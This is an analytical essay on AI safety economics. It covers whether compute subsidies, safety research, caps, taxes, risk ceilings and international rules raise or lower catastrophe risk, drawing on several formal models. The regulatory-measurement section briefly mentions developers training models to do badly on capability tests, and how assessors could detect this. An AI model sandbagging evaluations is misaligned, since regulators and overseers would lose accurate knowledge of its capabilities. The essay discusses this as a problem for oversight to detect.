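A discount on compute makes safety work cheaper, but it makes capability cheaper as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study this kind of subsidy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each firm in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. The firm's performance p and safety s are:

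p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more compute. If an exponent is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much compute to double its output. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so that 1% more performance reduces the firm's safety by roughly θ%. It can be negative if only safe products perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

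The number s is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster. If s is 12, the odds are 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, or 92%. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause a disaster, so the survival probability P is the product of these probabilities. The firms also compete for a prize worth 1. Each firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. A disaster cancels the prize and costs every firm d. With compute at price r, a firm's expected payoff is:

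P × q − (1 − P) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

Suppose compute gets cheaper and a firm multiplies both X_s and X_p by c. Its performance rises by a factor of c^β, which makes safety harder, so s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, quadrupling both inputs multiplies s by 4^(−0.25), or about 0.71. The firm's odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, even though it uses four times as much compute for safety. To keep its old odds at the higher performance, it would need eight times its original safety compute.

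Jensen and colleagues found that when the firms are identical, cheaper compute lowers the survival probability if θ is greater than α/β, and raises it if θ is smaller. They could not solve the model with algebra alone, so they computed the firms' best choices numerically for many combinations of parameter values. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs.

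The 29% fall overstates the effect on total risk, because firms don't have to keep dividing their compute in the same way. The table solves the model for two identical firms with the same exponents. A disaster costs each firm as much as winning would gain it (d = 1), and without a subsidy each firm has odds of 12 to 1. The compute columns compare each case with the one without a subsidy:

| Subsidy | Compute for safety | Compute for performance | Chance of disaster |
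|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.8% |
| Free research that doubles A | 0.81 | 1.54 | 11.7% |
| Safety compute at a quarter of the price | 3.25 | 1.54 | 11.7% |
| All compute at a quarter of the price | 4.33 | 3.05 | 16.2% |

When all compute gets cheaper, firms put a larger share of it into safety, but not enough to make up for the extra performance, so the chance of disaster rises by 1.4 percentage points. Free safety research lowers the chance of disaster, even though firms cut their own safety compute by 19% (crowding out) and raise their performance compute by 54% (risk compensation). If they had changed neither, the chance would have fallen to 7.8%, so their responses offset about 55% of the potential reduction. A discount on only safety compute leads to the same risk as the free research, but it does so by getting firms to do more safety work themselves.

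Free research doesn't backfire in this example partly because the prize is fixed. Extra performance can raise a firm's chance of winning the prize but not the prize's value. Trammell's developer, by contrast, gets more value from every increase in capability.

Nobody knows whether θ is greater than α/β for the most dangerous AI systems. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They also cite one study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, and they treat this as a case where cheaper inputs might increase safety. But harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence about preventing a catastrophe.

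### A discount for one firm

A funder could give cheap compute to a single firm instead. Cloud companies already offer some AI developers special prices, and Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. In their model, a modest discount for one firm can make a disaster more likely, while a large enough discount brings the survival probability as close to 100% as the funder likes.

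With a modest discount, the favoured firm still has a serious rival, so it uses some of its cheap compute to increase performance. The rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* warns that safety can be especially low when one developer is only slightly ahead. With a huge discount, the rival has almost no chance of winning, so the favoured firm can put its cheap compute into safety.

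In the example with two firms, the chance of disaster rises only from 14.8% to 14.9% if one firm pays a third of the normal price for safety, and falls to 14.0% if it pays about a twelfth. To halve the original risk, the funder would have to cut the price to less than a thousandth of normal. A funder with enough money to do that would also be choosing which company gets to control advanced AI.

The benefit from a very large discount depends on the prize being fixed. Once the favoured firm is almost sure to win, it gains almost nothing from more performance, so it spends on safety instead. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would no longer be strictly true if firms valued performance for its own sake, for instance because they wanted advanced AI sooner. A firm with no serious rivals would then be like Trammell's single developer, and could use its cheap compute to build a more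 dangerous system.

Redwood Research gives a reason to be more hopeful about strengthening a developer that shares the funder's concerns and is hurrying only because of a rival. If each further increase in its speed of progress benefits such a developer less than the last, it will use part of any new advantage to improve safety. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

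In the model, subsidising the more careful firm is better only in some cases, depending on how the firms differ. If one firm thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the first, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the firms differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one that would lose less. That firm is more likely to cut corners on safety when it falls behind, and a lead reduces the pressure to do so. The more cautious firm compromises less on safety even without help.

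The effect of a subsidy also depends on whether it goes to the firm that is better at producing performance or to the weaker one. When θ is high, meaning that safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the weaker firm narrows the gap between the two and makes both more willing to cut corners. It is then better to help the stronger firm, although at very high values of θ it is best to subsidise neither. When θ is low, widening the gap can do more harm than good, because the weaker firm would have invested in safety if it had stayed competitive.

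### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Some economists think society should spend far more on AI safety than it does. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US government agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

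Jones's main example has a 1% risk of human extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. All of these figures exclude the lives of future generations.

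In this model, AI adoption doesn't respond to safety spending. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and that the extinction risk depends only on how much people spend to reduce it. Income follows a fixed path, which Jones called an "exogenous endowment" in an August 2025 slide presentation. The offset share is therefore zero by assumption. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes safety spending as money diverted from the AI race, which would slow the race. In the model, the money comes out of people's consumption instead, and AI progress continues as before.

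Jones's formula can be adjusted for an offset if changes in behaviour undo the same fraction of the risk reduction at every level of spending. With an offset of 50%, the best amount to spend in the main example falls from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. It falls to 5.9% at 60% and to zero above about 76%. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to small offsets like those researchers have found for seat belts, but not to an offset close to 100%. In his slides, Jones also suggests a much smaller budget of about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. In the main example, that would be worth spending unless the offset were above about three quarters.

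This adjustment treats all the extra risk as a loss. But if developers respond to safety spending by building more capable AI, people may also get richer faster, which Jones's model leaves out because it holds income fixed. If society itself chose how much AI to adopt and judged the risks correctly, then by the envelope argument, its freedom to adjust adoption could only make safety spending more valuable, and Jones's model would understate that value.

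If companies make the choice and ignore most of the harm, the model could badly overstate the benefit of safety research. In the example where society's k is 10, raising S from 2 to 4 would be worth 1.90 to society if the developer kept C = 1. Once the developer changes C in response, society instead loses 0.53, plus whatever it paid for the research.

Jones recognises that AI companies' decisions do huge harm to other people, and leaves competition between the companies as an open question. So the estimate is a strong argument that reducing the risk would be worth a lot of money, but it doesn't show that a particular safety subsidy would reduce the risk.

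### Conditions for a backfire

No single condition guarantees that a subsidy will backfire, but a subsidy is more likely to raise the chance of catastrophe when:

- Fear of a catastrophe is holding the developer back from a system that would be worth much more to it.
- The subsidy makes that stronger system safer, and not only the one the developer was going to deploy anyway.
- The subsidy is too small to make up for the extra danger of the stronger system.
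- The developer buys little safety of its own, so free research adds to S instead of replacing work the developer would have paid for.
- The developer can spend the subsidy on capability, and safety gets harder quickly as performance rises (θ is greater than α/β).
- The subsidy brings rivals closer together when θ is high, or gives one of them a lead too small to discourage the others.
- The developer overestimates how much safer the subsidised work has made its system.

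## Taxes, caps and rules that preserve the safety gain

A developer can't charge everyone who benefits from its published safety research, so it tends to do too little. It may also build too powerful a system too soon, because other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A safety subsidy deals with the first problem but can make the second worse. A government that wants to keep the whole safety gain therefore usually needs two policies, one to support safety work and one to limit capability or speed.

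In Trammell's model, a developer with k = 1 responds to a breakthrough that doubles S from 2 to 4 by raising C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 47%. Without the breakthrough, a cap at C = 1 would have no effect, because the developer already chooses C = 1. With both the breakthrough and the cap, survival rises from 61% to 78%.

### One breakthrough under five policies

The table compares the cap with other policies a government could adopt after the same breakthrough. The developer's expected value includes any tax it pays or payment it receives.

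| Policy once S is 4 | C | Survival | Offset share | Developer's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 47% | 178% | 1.89 |
| Cap at C = 1 | 1 | 78% | 0% | 1.56 |
| Tax of two thirds on the gains from AI | 1 | 78% | 0% | 1.04 |
| Payment of 2 if there is no catastrophe | 1 | 78% | 0% | 3.12 |
| Limit on risk at its old level | 2 | 61% | 100% | 1.82 |

A tax on gains at rate t leaves the developer with (1 − t)C if there is no catastrophe. The developer's best choice is then C = S − k/(1 − t). With k = 1 and S = 4, a 50% tax lowers C only from 3 to 2, and bringing C back to 1 requires a rate of two thirds.

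When k = 0, the tax has no effect at any rate below 100%, because the developer cares only about C × P and taking the same share of every gain doesn't change its best choice. The tax does change the choice of a developer with k = 1, because it reduces the gains from AI but not the value of life without AI. A government would therefore have to know k to set the rate. For a developer with k = 0.5, the rate would have to be 80% to hold C at its old level of 1.5.

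A charge on each unit of capability doesn't have this weakness, because the developer pays it before deployment and loses the money whether or not the system turns out to be safe. A charge of about 0.39 per unit holds C at 1 when k = 1, and a charge of about 0.30 holds C at its old level of 2 when k = 0.

The payment works by giving the developer more to lose in a catastrophe. If the developer receives b as long as no catastrophe happens, its best choice is C = S − k − b. To keep C unchanged when S rises, b has to equal the increase, whatever k is. But the policy is expensive, because the government pays 1.56 on average to restrain a developer whose system is worth only 1 to it, and might also have to pay companies that never intended to build anything dangerous.

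A cap can stay the same when safety improves, but if S doubled again to 8, the tax rate would have to rise from 67% to 86% and the payment from 2 to 6.

However, a cap weakens a developer's own incentive to invest in safety. With 2 units of free research, the earlier developer that buys safety at 0.2 a unit brings S to 6. Under a cap at C = 1, it would raise S only to about 2.6. Survival would still rise from 61% to 68%, but it would have reached 85% if the developer had kept S at 6. Free research is therefore more useful under a cap. Doubling it from 2 units to 4 doesn't change survival without a cap, but raises it from 68% to 78% with one.

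### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk ceiling is the highest chance of catastrophe that a developer may accept. Before the breakthrough, the developer in the table accepted a risk of 39%. If regulators set the ceiling there, the developer can still move to C = 2 after the breakthrough. The ceiling prevents a backfire, but it lets the developer use the whole safety gain to increase capability. To preserve the gain, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to 22%. A ceiling of about 31% would allow C = 1.5, which divides the gain between safety and capability.

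Companies' own safety policies can act as a fixed cap on risk. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra after judging its new safeguards good enough. If that standard always allows the same remaining risk, each improvement in safeguards lets the company release a stronger model. When a company goes as far as its policy allows, the stronger model's added risk offsets 100% of the safety gain, and the public is no safer. The offset is smaller if the company stops short of the limit or tightens its standard over time.

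A fixed standard that covers only the safeguard can be even weaker. Suppose a company may deploy any model whose filter stops 90% of attempted cyberattacks. A stronger model could succeed in four times as many of the attempts that get past the filter and still meet the standard.

Still, a good argument for risk ceilings is that they give developers an incentive to improve safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a limit such as 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. A company could then advance faster by using a safer design, even a much less efficient one, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaves. In the example above, at S = 4, a little more safety is worth about three times as much to the developer under the old risk ceiling as under the cap at C = 1, because the ceiling lets it increase capability as safety improves.

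But mistakes about safety do more damage under a ceiling. If regulators believe S is 4 when it is really 3, they allow C = 2 and survival is 51%. With the cap at C = 1, the same mistake leaves survival at 72%.

A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. In Gan's scenario for a single company, a ceiling of about 4.9% a month would permit a total risk of 77% over 30 months. The risk in his simulations is far lower, because the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time. A risk budget for the whole period would limit the total directly.

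If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling keeps the monthly hazard fixed but lengthens the delay. Under a rule about how companies divide their computing power, the risk rises instead and the delay stays the same. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Gan also used ten assumptions about how safety research works to test rules that each delay development by up to a year. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points under some assumptions and raised it by as much as 24 under others. The ceiling slows development mostly at the end, when waiting with a dangerous system can do more harm than good.

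### What regulators would have to measure

A cap on C requires a measure of capability, and ideally of how widely a company deploys its systems. The AI Futures Project suggests combining test results, including some from private tests, into a single index. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. Assessors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see what it can do, and by searching the company's records for signs of such training. Assessors would also need access to models the company uses only internally, which a cap on released models would not cover.

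Computing power is easier to count. Another of the project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. This combines the two instruments by reserving computing power for safety and limiting how fast capabilities can improve.

Enforcing it would still be difficult, because much research improves both safety and capability. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the research they count as safety work. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the research improves safety. It would also ban companies from buying AI-generated training data, so that they couldn't sell computing power to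 an outside firm and get capability research back.

Taxes avoid some of these difficulties if they fall on something already measured. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that utilities already record how much electricity data centres use, and that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority. But separating the electricity used for AI from the rest is much harder, and companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. An electricity tax would also fall on safety tests as well as training, so it could slow a company down while making its systems less safe.

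A risk ceiling involves the most judgement, because it requires an estimate of the danger itself. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A rule about computing power leaves less room for either, because it applies to every company in the same way.

Even an accurate assessment does little if nobody has to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework that would require a government body to evaluate each model before release. The evaluator couldn't block a release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Such a rule may make a company's estimate of S more accurate, but it doesn't limit C.

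### Fines that a company cannot pay

A government could fine developers for causing a catastrophe instead of paying them for avoiding one. In the example, a fine of 2 has the same effect on C as a payment of 2, because each widens the gap between the developer's payoffs from survival and catastrophe by 2. But a company has limited liability, so a court can't collect more than the company owns. If the court could collect only 0.5, the developer would choose C = 2.5 and the chance of survival would be 54%.

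The government could instead demand a deposit of 2 before deployment and return it if nothing goes wrong. This would avoid the problem of unpaid fines at no cost to the government. However, neither a fine nor a deposit adds much deterrence against a catastrophe that would kill everyone, since the developer's staff and owners wouldn't be alive to bear the loss. A payment for survival still works in that case because it makes surviving more valuable.

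With deposits and payments, a government would also have to decide how many years without a catastrophe must pass before a company receives the money. A company close to that date would have a strong reason to hide an accident. Caps and charges on capability don't depend on what anyone can collect or prove after a disaster.

### Slowing careless developers or helping careful ones

Developers may be able to influence one another without a regulator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is more successful.

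When winning matters far more than the income along the way, developers as a group do better by taking precautions if the risk of disaster from skipping them is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of a developer who skips precautions relative to one who takes them. But skipping them remains the more successful strategy until the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, most developers end up skipping precautions, which makes the group worse off.

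Han and colleagues' thresholds imply that a safety breakthrough could backfire, although they don't study one. If a breakthrough cut the risk posed by skipping precautions from 80% to 60%, most developers who had been careful would become careless.

A careful developer in the model can punish a careless one by slowing it down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can also reward another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds that developer up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Between the two thresholds, punishment generally reduces carelessness at least as well as rewards do, and it can help even when it slows the punisher as much as its target. Rewards work better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more.

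When the risk is below 33%, punishment can suppress fast development that would benefit the group. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore think that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that strong punishments suit technologies that are clearly dangerous.

That advice fits AI catastrophes poorly. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, the group would be better off with precautions at risks far below 33%, so excessive punishment would be less of a worry. The model also assumes that careful development is perfectly safe. If it still carries some danger, helping careful developers go faster could add to the risk.

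### Rules that reach only one company

A rule can fail because it applies to the wrong company. Many products combine one company's general AI model with further work by another, such as a firm that turns a chatbot into a medical assistant. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that does some safety work first and a specialist that adds more. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. In the model, a regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company's stage.

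Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally and have the same costs. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist's final product but none for the general developer, the general developer can stop its own safety work and leave the specialist to do all of it. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38.

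Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak safety minimum applied only to the specialist backfires however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets part of it. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. This is crowding out rather than risk compensation, because the general developer cuts its safety work even if it doesn't build a more capable model.

Rules for both companies can do much better. If the regulator requires safety of 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both gain because each wants the other to do more safety work but can't trust it to keep a promise to do so. Their profits rise because customers in this model pay for safety. A rule against a catastrophe that customers don't expect or pay to avoid might have to cost the companies money.

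### A safety quota and a common pace

Gan's race between three companies allows a direct comparison of a rule about safety work and a rule about speed. Under a common pace, every company puts the same share of its computing power into capability research, at the level that is best for the three companies together. The table gives the chance of catastrophe:

| | 5% of computing power for safety | 25% for safety |
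|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% | 54% |
| Companies follow a common pace | 6% | 4% |

When every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing companies raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46% if they had stayed at 50%. The increase therefore offsets about 26% of the gain. The common pace accounts for most of the reduction in the table.

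One company can't achieve much of this reduction alone. If it slows to the common pace, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A voluntary agreement would also be unstable, because each company would gain by speeding up again. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not any one laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

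If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than the assumed 75%, the common pace still lowers it, to about 4%, but there is much less risk to remove.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

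The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass while building a much more dangerous system. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

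In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work, but the table suggests how much risk would remain. The Accord says that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Gan points out that a law would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed. His model can't be used to judge how well the audits would work. If an audit revealed that a company had overestimated its safeguards, the company might slow down, an effect the model leaves out.

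### Foreign rivals and the cost of waiting

A developer in one country can cancel the whole benefit of a cap in another. Suppose two developers like Trammell's, both with k = 1, work in different countries and don't compete for a market, but a catastrophe caused by either would destroy both. At S = 2, each chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 37%.

| Policy once S is 4 | C at home | C abroad | Survival |
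|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3 | 3 | 22% |
| Cap at home only | 1 | 3 | 37% |
| Cap in both countries | 1 | 1 | 61% |

The domestic cap prevents the breakthrough from backfiring, but the chance of survival only returns to its old level. The foreign developer might take even more risk if it also won customers from the restricted one.

Fear of losing a lead also limits how long a country is willing to wait. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's race, if the companies share a pace that can delay AI by at most a year, the best pace leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% when there is no limit on the delay. The AI Futures Project also says that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

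Countries could also try to extend the rules abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes creating an international agency to certify each country's regulation and denying advanced chips to countries without certification. This depends on a few countries continuing to control the supply of those chips. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using US-China talks to agree on guidelines for rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to check compliance.

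A cap also makes people give up some of the benefits of AI. In the example with one developer, the cap at C = 1 lowers the developer's expected value from 1.89 to 1.56. If society gets the same benefits from AI but has more to lose, the cap is worthwhile once society's k is above about 2.1.

Customers may lose little in the long run if a company delays development to work on safety. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan while serving fewer customers. In the cheapest version of his scenario that meets the risk ceiling, the first stage lasts 7.5 months and the remaining chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years but only 4.1% over five years, because services grow so quickly later.

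A cap that never changes can eventually become worse than no cap. If S reached 20, a society with k = 10 would get an expected value of 10.46 with the cap at C = 1, 11.22 with no cap, and 12.13 with the cap raised to C = 10.
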